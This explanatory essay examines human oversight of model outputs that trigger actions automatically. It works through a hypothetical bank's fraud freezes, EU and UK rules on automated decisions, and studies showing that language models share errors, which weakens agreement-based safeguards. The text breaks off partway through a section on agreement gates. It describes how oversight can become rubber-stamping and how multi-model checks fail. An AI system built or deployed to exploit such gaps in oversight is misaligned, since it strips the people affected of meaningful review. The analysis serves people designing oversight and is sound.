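# Human oversight when model outputs trigger decisions automatically

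## What changes when nobody reads the output before it takes effect

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that this is deliberate work, done by someone who has the job, the training for it and the power to intervene. The job depends on where the model's output goes. In some systems, a person reads the output, weighs it against whatever else they know, and decides whether to act. In others, the output automatically triggers an action, such as freezing an account or stopping a benefit payment, and the person affected is often the first to learn of it.

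An advisory output is one that a person reads and weighs before anyone acts. If the output instead triggers an action without a person deciding on that case, the action is automatic. The same model may be used either way, but a person who reads the outputs provides a good deal of protection that no specification mentions. An organisation that removes the reader may not notice that it has lost this protection.

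### One flag, followed twice

A hypothetical bank screens 10,000 accounts a day. On a typical day, 100 are fraudulent and 9,900 are honest. The bank runs three models, and each flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 5% of the honest ones. A missed fraud costs 600 euros and a wrongful freeze costs 900. A human review costs 18 euros and takes 20 minutes.

A model flags a customer who received 8,000 euros from a stranger and sent most of it to a new payee two hours later. Money mules, who move stolen money through their own accounts, show the same pattern.

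If the flag is only advice, a reviewer opens the file and finds a note from the branch, which the model could not access, saying that the customer is selling one car and buying another. Without the note, she could have phoned the customer while the account stayed open, or held the one payment and left the rest of the account alone. If this were the fifteenth car sale flagged that morning, she would probably mention it to a colleague, and somebody would find out that an update had changed how the model treats payments from a car-sales website. If she does freeze the account, her name is on the decision and the customer can ask her for reasons.

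A person who reads a model's output before it takes effect checks facts the model lacks, delays the action, chooses a milder step, notices when many odd outputs appear at once, and is accountable for the result, though her job description may mention none of this.

If the same flag goes instead to a program whose only command is "freeze", the account is frozen in under a second. Nobody checks the note in the branch system, and the payment for the new car bounces. The other fourteen sellers also lose access to their accounts. The bank learns of the pattern when complaints reach its call centre, where staff can say only that "the system" did it.

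*Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine roles that a person in an automated process may play. Correcting errors, acting as a backstop when the system fails, slowing things down and carrying responsibility are close to the reader's five functions. Others have little to do with accuracy, such as respecting the dignity of the person affected or preserving a job. The article criticises lawmakers for requiring a human without saying what the human is for. An organisation that removes the human can make the same mistake if it doesn't identify what the human was for. Each function needs its own substitute. An appeals desk can answer for a freeze but cannot delay it, and a daily limit on freezes contains a wave of errors but does not check any facts.

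Disclaimers, explanations and displayed confidence stop working as safeguards when nobody reads them, even if the output still includes them. A line stating that a score is not proof of fraud has no effect on a program that takes in only the flag. An explanation such as "large transfer to a new payee" might remind a reviewer of the branch note, but here there is no reviewer. A reviewer who sees a confidence of 60% has reason to look harder, while the program freezes the account just as it would at 99%, unless someone has written a rule that treats the two differently. Such a rule uses the confidence as a threshold, and the bank has to test whether it is accurate enough for that.

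Gaube and colleagues break oversight into steps. For monitoring to succeed, the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority to intervene and a workable way to do so. A warning printed on an output that nobody reads meets only the first of these conditions.

Explanations can help the people who read them, but they can also mislead them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. When a wrong machine recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. If nobody reads the explanation before the action, it can neither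 help nor mislead at that stage, though it may still be useful afterwards, when the customer contests the freeze.

### Errors and base rates

A false positive is a flag on an honest account, and a false negative is a fraudulent account with no flag. While the output is advice, a false positive takes up 20 minutes of somebody's time. Once a flag automatically freezes the account, each false positive becomes a wrongful action, meaning an automatic action in a case that did not call for one. A missed case is one that called for action and got none.

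How many of a model's flags are right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all screened accounts that really are fraudulent. At the bank that is 1%. One model's day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest accounts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are on fraudulent accounts, even though the model catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags only 5% of honest customers. Honest accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of them comes to 495 false flags. If half of the 10,000 accounts were fraudulent, the same model would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, and about 95% of its flags would be right.

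The daily costs below are calculated from the table, assuming that a correct freeze costs nothing and prevents the whole loss. If the bank did nothing about fraud, it would lose 100 × 600 = 60,000 euros. If it froze every account that one model flags, it would pay 495 × 900 = 445,500 euros for wrongful freezes and lose 10 × 600 = 6,000 to missed frauds. The total of 451,500 euros is about seven and a half times the cost of doing nothing. If people reviewed all 585 flags and judged every one correctly, the reviews would cost 10,530 euros, and the missed frauds would bring the total to 16,530. The reviews would take 195 hours, a full working day for about 24 people.

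Reviewers let some false flags through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The bank could also use its two other models and freeze an account only when several models agree. This would reduce false flags, though by less if the models make mistakes on the same accounts. Still, a model good enough to advise reviewers can do severe damage when the same model acts alone.

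Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to flag people for benefit fraud and send questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they didn't reply, the software charged them with fraud and began taking their tax refunds and wages, with no person involved at any point. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these fraud findings to be wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part.

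The difference between 93% and 44% may not be entirely due to reviewers, because the audit was not an experiment and the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the start. The figures are consistent with reviewers stopping many errors. But a process in which 44% of fraud findings are false is still a bad one, so the figures are not evidence that adding a reviewer makes a poor system safe.

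### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, the system doesn't act until a person approves. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* describes this as inserting a human between the machine and the outcome. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody watches individual cases. People may still study the totals, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. That can lead to the model being retrained later, but it doesn't help a customer whose account has already been frozen.

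Writers use these phrases loosely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), for instance, applies "in the loop" to any practice of embedding human oversight in an AI decision process, a definition broad enough to include some people who only watch. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, offers a finer scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels, shown here as they would apply to the bank.

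| Level | What happens to a suspicious account |
|---|---|
| 1 | Staff find it and decide what to do without software |
| 2 | Software lists all the possible steps |
| 3 | Software narrows the list to a few steps |
| 4 | Software recommends one step |
| 5 | Software carries out that step if a person approves |
| 6 | Software carries it out after a set time unless a person vetoes it |
| 7 | Software carries it out, then informs a person |
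| 8 | Software carries it out and informs a person only on request |
| 9 | Software carries it out and informs a person only if its own rules call for that |
| 10 | Software does everything and takes no account of people |

The most important difference for oversight is between levels 5 and 6. Both designs give a named reviewer the power to say no, so they look almost alike on paper. But at level 6 the account freezes unless she objects, so it will freeze if she is out ill. At level 5 it would stay open, because the freeze needs her approval.

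The scale can apply separately to each of the four kinds of work that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The bank can fully automate the gathering and analysis and still leave the selection to a person. They also insist that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them, so when software takes over part of the work, the staff's remaining work changes too.

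### What automation leaves for people to do

The classic account of why the remaining work gets harder is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control. Bainbridge argues that designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection and tend to be the difficult part of the job. The operator must also take over when the automation fails, which is when conditions are abnormal and the work calls for more skill than usual.

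Operators also lose skill when they only watch. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they learn to control a process only by acting on it and seeing the result. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may therefore now be inexperienced. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

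Watching is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The organisation also asks the operator to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though it installed the computer to make those decisions better or faster than the operator could.

A bank reviewer who reads every flagged account sees hundreds of harmless car sales and house deposits, and learns from them what unusual but legitimate activity looks like. If software handles the clear cases, she sees only the doubtful ones, and a colleague hired two years later has no experience with the clear ones.

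It is unclear how far an argument about process plants applies to account files. The part about physical control and its fine adjustments of timing does not apply, and reading a file is more absorbing than watching a dial. The part about feedback seems to apply more strongly, because a plant operator sees the effect of a wrong move fairly soon, whereas a reviewer who clears an account may never hear whether it was fraudulent. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. The bank could do the equivalent cheaply by regularly sending its reviewers a share of ordinary flags and telling them how the cases turned out.

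### When waiting for a person does more harm

Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it costs, for failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. If no reliable response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argued, the plant should not be built.

Emergency braking in cars is a clear everyday example of a system that acts before anyone reads its output. When sensors detect an imminent collision, the system applies the brakes itself, because a driver who has failed to react has no time left to consider a recommendation. Requiring the driver's approval would lose most of the safety benefit. MITRE's *PARTS Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) summarises a study of police-reported crashes in 16 US states, which found that cars with the system had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from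 46% in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% in those of 2021 to 2023. For single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians and others outside a vehicle, it was only 9%. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, adopted a rule to make the technology standard on new cars, it projected that this would save at least 360 lives a year.

Consistency is another advantage. A fixed, deterministic program gives the same answer to the same input in the morning and at the end of a night shift, and it does not treat two identical customers differently because one was rude on the telephone. A language model that samples its answers at random does not guarantee this consistency. A consistent program also repeats its mistakes, so it can misjudge every car seller, whereas twenty-four reviewers would each misjudge different ones.

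Instant payments also leave banks too little time for human review. EU law requires that an instant payment in euros can reach the payee's account within 10 seconds, according to *Instant Payments Regulation* (2025), a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send such payments since 9 October 2025, according to the European Central Bank's summary, also titled *Instant Payments Regulation*. A 20-minute review is 120 times as long as the 10-second limit, so software will have decided whether a suspicious transfer goes through before a reviewer opens the file.

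This is a strong argument for stopping a transfer automatically, but a much weaker one for freezing an account. When a car brakes for no reason, the driver notices at once and can drive on, although the sudden stop may frighten the driver behind or cause a crash. A customer whose account is frozen may find out at a supermarket checkout and wait days for someone to undo it. Once the suspicious transfer has been stopped, the bank usually has 20 minutes to decide whether to freeze the rest of the account.

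## How to tell whether a system advises or decides

The bank could have a reviewer click "approve" on every freeze and call its models advisory. Whether they are advisory depends on what she can do, and actually does, before the customer's card stops working. This also matters legally, because EU and UK privacy laws give people extra protection when decisions are fully automated.

### What to check

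The first test is whether a person sees the case before the output takes effect. If an account freezes at 9:00 and a reviewer opens the file at 9:20, the freeze was automatic, even if she lifts it at 9:40. A review that the affected person requests after an automatic decision, which lawyers call human intervention, may repair the damage, but it comes too late to make the output advisory.

The reviewer also needs the means to reach her own conclusion. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, proposed criteria for this in a draft of March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). They describe meaningful human involvement, which is review before a decision takes effect, by someone able and entitled to change it. The reviewer should:

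- assess the decision at a point where her review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

For a system to count as advising, a human reviewer has to consider every person's case. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks, since the cases nobody checks have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement either.

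The draft list does not mention how much time the reviewer has. Wagner et al. (2025) add that question, and also ask which options the reviewer has and what data she can see. A reviewer whose screen offers only "freeze" and "ignore" cannot hold a single payment, however good her judgement.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out that staff with the authority to overrule a system may hesitate to use it, for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right. Some overseers have no such authority, such as the external advisory group that England's exams regulator set up when it used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. The group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

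The last check is how often the final decision differs from the model's output. If reviewers never overturn the model, they may be adding nothing, but the overturn rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often the model is wrong. When 99% of a model's flags are right, a perfect reviewer overturns 1% of them. At the bank, only 90 of one model's 585 daily flags are right, so a perfect reviewer would overturn the other 495, or 85%. A reviewer who overturns 1% of those flags is letting nearly every mistake through. A high rate proves little either, since a reviewer who tossed a coin would overturn half. A better measure is the catch rate, the share of the model's mistakes that reviewers stop, though the bank can calculate it only if it finds out which flags were wrong.

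### A supervisor who approves batches

Suppose the bank sends all 585 flags to one supervisor in lists of 50. She spends ten minutes on each full list, occasionally removes a name, and approves the rest together. The bank freezes an account only after she approves it. She has the authority to remove anyone from the list and understands the models, so she would easily meet several of the ICO's criteria.

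But she has 12 seconds for each account, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The list gives a name and a score, without the branch note about the car sale. If she correctly strikes out six honest customers in a day, she still freezes the accounts of 489 others, and her click is the only part of those freezes that isn't automatic.

If she read five files in each list properly and approved the rest unread, those five customers would have had a meaningful review and the other 45 would not. One workflow can therefore be advisory for some people and automatic for others, and an average over the whole list would hide this.

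The ICO also gives an example in which a person makes the decision. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews that employee's attendance data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

### A tool that removes applicants before anyone looks

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a job. Its software ranks them and rejects the bottom 900, and a recruiter carefully reads the remaining 100 and invites ten people to interview. An auditor who studied only the recruiter's work would find that she turned down 90 of the 100 people the software put forward, and might conclude that she makes her own judgments. She does for those 100, but the other 900 outcomes all matched the software's output, and no person was in a position to change them.

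In the UK, the ICO's draft does not treat software as making a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A filter that rejects everyone without a compulsory nursing licence would probably qualify for this exception. Software that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to perform would not, because it evaluates them. The bank's rule "freeze when all three models agree" would not qualify either, even though staff wrote it, because each model has already evaluated the customer.

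Software can also select which cases a person should assess. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies may select cases this way without a specific law, provided they first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, reassess it periodically, and have a person meaningfully assess the selected cases. The sorting may be technically identical to the recruiter's filter, but the people selected here get a human assessment before anything further happens to them, whereas the job applicants who are filtered out lose their chance because nobody will look at their applications.

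### SCHUFA and the score that another firm follows

One company may calculate a score and say that it only supplies information, while another uses the score to make the final decision but cannot explain the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

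SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay what they borrow. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the EU court whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

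The Court answered that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability, and that SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

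The Court treated the calculation of the score as a decision in itself, which closed a gap in OQ's protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed her an explanation of the logic behind the score. The lender might have owed her one but would generally have been unable to give it. Under the Court's reading, putting a loan officer at the end of the process does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22. The Dutch government drew the same conclusion in a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

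The Court gave no figure for "strongly", or for the "determining role" it also wrote of. It did not investigate how lenders behave, and relied instead on the Wiesbaden court's description, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. Any figure would also depend on which cases are counted. If a lender refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores and 40 of 100 with high scores, its decisions match the scores in 158 of 200 cases, or 79%, which looks like a fair amount of independent judgement. The 98% refusal rate for low scores is more relevant, because the Court's reasoning concerned people whose scores were too low.

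The test is also awkward for the scoring company, because whether its score counts as a decision can depend on whether a bank follows it blindly or weighs it against other evidence. The German regional court LG Bayreuth suggested a solution in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). If a firm pays for scores, the court presumes they decisively influenced the firm's decision unless someone proves otherwise.

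It is also unclear how far the judgment applies inside a single company. The invented bank runs its own models and employs its own reviewers, so it cannot say that somebody else holds the explanation. The Court's argument about a gap in protection is therefore much weaker in this case, and the quality of the bank's review matters more.

### Refused within a minute

An Austrian case illustrates the SCHUFA test. In October 2023, a service acting for a consumer applied for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The man received an email welcoming him as a customer. The supplier's system then fetched his score from the credit agency KSV1870, and he received a second email refusing him on credit grounds. The two emails arrived within one minute.

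Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), concluded that no person could have checked the documents, queried the database, made a decision and written the message in one minute. A later letter from the supplier suggested that the company automatically refused anyone with a score of 400 or more, on a scale where higher is worse. The man put his score at 403. A three-hour wait would not have proved that a person reviewed the case, because software can delay an email.

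The supplier argued that the refusal had not affected the man significantly, since he had found another contract. The authority disagreed, because the other contract was less favourable and household energy is a basic need. It held that both companies had made automated decisions, KSV1870 by calculating the score and the supplier by acting on it.

Only KSV1870's decision broke Article 22. The agency had no contract with the man, no consent from him and no law authorising what it did. The supplier could rely on the exception for contracts because the authority accepted that the supplier had no realistic alternative to automation. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. At 30 minutes each, even 6,000 would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time staff. The supplier still broke the law by failing to tell the man about the automated decision or its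 logic.

A person could check only the applications that the score would reject, so the staffing argument, which assumes that someone would have to check them all, is weaker than it looks. If one in ten were rejected, the same calculation would give 300 hours a month, or about two full-time staff. A large number of cases is a good reason to automate acceptances, but it doesn't mean that refusals must be automated too. The decision was not final in September 2025, when noyb (2025), the privacy group that represented the man, said it expected the companies to appeal.

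### The EU and UK rules compared

Articles 22A to 22D replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. They differ from the EU rule mainly in their starting point.

| | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed, with restrictions |
| What makes a decision automated | "Based solely on automated processing", with no further definition | No meaningful human involvement in taking the decision |
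| Main limits | Needs contractual necessity, legal authorisation or explicit consent; stricter rules for sensitive data | Stricter conditions for sensitive data; not available on the legal basis called "recognised legitimate interest" |

The EU and UK rules both apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The ICO says that automatically freezing an account over suspected fraud can qualify. In the UK, the bank could freeze accounts automatically if it respected the limits and provided the required safeguards. In the EU, it would first need one of the three exceptions, perhaps a national law on fraud prevention. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but meeting that duty does not determine whether a decision is automated under the GDPR.

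The UK definition gives organisations more direct guidance on what to look for, but it leaves open whether a second firm's score counts as a decision. The ICO's draft describes a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what somebody does next. A credit score could fit that description, but the SCHUFA judgment does not bind UK courts, so a UK scoring company could still argue that only its client decides.

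The closest real parallel to the bank's freeze is a Dutch case against Uber. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined the company 824,990,000 euros over incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaints, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process.

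Uber has appealed. Its spokesperson said that company policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The test above depends on whether those reviews took place before the deactivations, because a driver whose account a reviewer later restores has already lost fares.

Neither set of rules is entirely settled. The UK regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November it still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, so the March criteria may change, though they are a good indication of its thinking.

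The Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of amendments to the GDPR and other EU laws, had not changed Article 22 by late October 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 21 October 2026) but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Commission's original proposal would let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. If the final law keeps that wording, a company in the Austrian supplier's position would no longer need the staffing argument.

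### Should heavy reliance count as automation?

The batch supervisor is an example of what Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* calls quasi-automation, in which people are included only to rubber-stamp an otherwise automated process. The term is useful because it distinguishes having a person in the process from having a person who affects the outcome. It also draws attention to liability, since the supervisor's name is on 579 freezes a day that she had no time to judge.

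Quasi-automation can develop without anyone planning it. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating autonomously and put effective oversight in place.

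This could burden tools that do leave people free to decide. Heavy reliance is sensible when a tool is good, and a careful reviewer who checks a very accurate model will agree with it nearly every time. Agreement rates alone therefore can't be used to distinguish her from someone who clicks without reading. An organisation that faces the same duties whether or not its reviewers are careful also has less reason to pay for careful ones, and might drop them.

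The EDPS proposal is milder than this objection suggests. Its presumption concerns how an organisation should supervise recommendation tools, and the EDPS explicitly does not claim that these tools are automated decision systems in law. Applying the presumption wrongly leads to some unnecessary oversight, whereas wrongly trusting reviewers who approve outputs without checking them harms people like the 489 honest customers.

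The objection would be stronger against a legal presumption that an organisation could not rebut. If regulators did create a legal presumption, they should let organisations rebut it by showing that their reviewers have enough time and information and stop wrong proposals. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the organisation because it can measure all of this, while a customer with a frozen account usually cannot find out whether anybody read the file.

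## How much agreement among models proves

An organisation that takes people out of a decision often adds models to compensate. The invented bank uses an agreement rule, which triggers an action when at least k of n models give the same answer. The bank sets both numbers at three, so it freezes an account only if all three models flag it. The bank's directors probably see this as a decision backed by two second opinions. The value of those opinions depends on how common shared errors are, meaning mistakes that several models make on the same case.

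### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual reason for trusting a vote goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published a theorem about group decisions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. An odd number of voters choose by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem needs two conditions:

- Competence: each voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
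- Independence: whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is.

If voters make errors independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% in a group of nine.

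Voters may not be independent even if they don't influence one another. For example, two jurors who never speak can both believe the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other shared causes, including concepts and methods the voters have in common, or a noisy room. The bank's models don't communicate, but they use the same transaction data and may have been trained on the same records of past fraud.

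The theorem may still fail if we consider only trials with a lying witness. The jurors' remaining mistakes in those trials might well be independent, but jurors may be wrong more often than right, which violates the competence condition. Adding jurors then makes the majority less likely to be right. If each juror is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

### A unanimous vote at the bank

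Each of the bank's three models flags 90% of fraudulent accounts and 5% of honest ones. If their errors are independent, all three flag an honest account with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125 and a fraudulent one with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. With 9,900 honest and 100 fraudulent accounts a day, that gives about 1.2 wrongful freezes and 72.9 correct ones. So 98.3% of the freezes are correct, compared with 15% of a single model's flags.

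Each independent flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 18, because a flag is 18 times as likely on a fraudulent account as on an honest one (90% against 5%). Before any model checks an account, the odds that it is fraudulent are 1 to 99. One flag raises them to 18 to 99, and three raise them to 5,832 (18³) to 99, or about 59 to 1.

Now suppose that 2% of honest customers have just moved abroad. They log in from a new country and send large sums to new payees, and all three models flag every one of them. Each model still flags 5% of honest accounts overall, so the bank's statistics on each model look exactly as they did before. Among the other 98% of honest customers, each model flags 0.03/0.98, or 3.06%, and there the errors are independent. The probability that all three flag an honest account is now

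0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306³ = 0.02003.

That is about 198 wrongful freezes a day. Both calculations assume that the models miss fraudulent accounts independently, so there are still 72.9 correct freezes a day, or 27% of the total. At 900 euros each, the wrongful freezes cost about 178,000 euros a day, roughly three times what the bank would lose by ignoring fraud altogether.

A unanimous vote is now only 36 times as likely on a fraudulent account as on an honest one. A flag from one model is 18 times as likely, so agreement from the second and third models just doubles the odds of fraud.

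More models of the same kind would not help. If the bank required ten of them to agree before freezing an account, it would still freeze the accounts of the 198 customers abroad, because every model wrongly flags them. Each added model would also miss some frauds that the others caught, so the bank would freeze only 35 fraudulent accounts a day. About 15% of its freezes would be correct, no better than if it acted on one model.

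### Effective votes and the all-wrong rate

Statisticians describe how far two models' errors coincide with a correlation, r. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err on the same cases. When some customers have moved abroad, any two of the bank's models both flag 2.09% of honest accounts. Independence would give 0.25%. The correlation is

r = (0.0209 − 0.05²) / (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.39.

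The effective number of votes is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the panel in use. For n models with an average correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from survey sampling. It gives the number of independent votes whose average would be about as noisy as the average of n correlated votes. The bank's three models have 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39), or about 1.7, effective votes. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, which here is about 2.6, so the bank can't reach three effective votes by adding more equally correlated models.

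The all-wrong rate is the share of cases that every model in the panel gets wrong. Among honest accounts, this rate determines how many a unanimous vote wrongly freezes. Pairwise correlations do not determine the all-wrong rate. At a second invented bank, for example, exactly two of the three models get each confusing account wrong.

| Honest accounts flagged by | Customers abroad mislead all three models | Confusing accounts mislead only two |
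|---|---|---|
| All three models | 198 | 0 |
| Exactly two models | 27 | 621 |
| Exactly one model | 837 | 243 |
| Each model, in total | 495 | 495 |
| Each pair of models, in total | 207 | 207 |

At both banks, each model flags 495 honest accounts and each pair of models shares 207 of them, so the correlation is 0.39 and the effective number of votes is 1.7. But a unanimous vote wrongly freezes 198 accounts at one bank and none at the other. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more models, no statistic based on pairs can determine the all-wrong rate, so the bank has to count the cases on which all its models fail.

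### Tests on language models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, almost the same as the bank's, and the nine models amounted to 2.18 effective votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted by a simulation with independent errors.

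All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Their unanimous answers were therefore wrong about once in 11 cases, compared with about once in 5,000 if their errors had been independent.

Kohli's figures also show why the number of possible answers matters. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but they gave the same wrong answer on only 29. On the other 22 they split between the two wrong answers, so a rule requiring unanimity would have blocked those decisions. That rule can't catch an error made by all of the bank's models about an honest customer, because the only possible wrong answer is "flag".

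Ambiguity explains little of the shortfall. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these errors may not be errors, but the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Kohli's panel, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, is out of date. In 2026, Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. The all-wrong rate was 5.2%, though with so few failures the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.1% to 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. No vote among these models, and no program that picks one of their answers, could score above 94.8% on these problems.

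A program graded the answers, and Chen acknowledges that such programs can mark down correct but wordy answers. A few of the 17 failures might therefore be grading errors. Such errors are less likely to explain the whole pattern of joint failures, which also appears in competitive programming, where Chen ran the code against tests and found 5 of 63 problems that all 18 models failed.

The question format greatly affected how often all the models failed. Chen found almost no multiple-choice science questions that every model got wrong, but when the same questions came without options, all the models failed on 10 of 79. Multiple choice gives weak models a chance of guessing correctly, which lowers the all-wrong rate. It also leaves few wrong answers to choose from, so models that err can easily pick the same one.

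*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines agreement as a sign of confidence. In one part of the study, graduate students put difficult four-option science questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1, 50 times each. In 77% of the results the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. Asking one model the same question repeatedly shows how consistent its answers are, but a consistent answer may still be wrong. If the bank ran one model three times, it would have even less reason to treat the results as three votes.

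Ding also compared gpt-4.1 with models from another company, Anthropic. On 15 of 46 questions, gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Given how often each model picked each option, chance would have produced about five matches. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not statistically clear for Claude Opus 4.7. These numbers are small, and Ding notes that some questions may have faulty answer keys.

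Answers that a model repeated more often were still more likely to be right in all twelve of Ding's main comparisons, though the relationship was weak to moderate. A program that stopped sampling once the answers converged used 60% fewer samples without making more errors. This is a good use of agreement because stopping by mistake does no more harm than would have occurred anyway.

These error rates don't apply directly to bank accounts, because the researchers chose hard questions and most accounts are easy to judge. But models shared errors in sentence comparison, mathematics, programming and science, so a bank that assumes its models are independent needs to test that assumption.

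### The case for an agreement gate

Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, argues the opposite and builds a working system on that basis to copy names, addresses and consultation hours from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Two models from different companies read each page. If they produced the same text for a field, the system accepted it, and if they differed, a person decided. A second pair of models and a second person repeated the work, and a final reviewer settled any differences between the two results.

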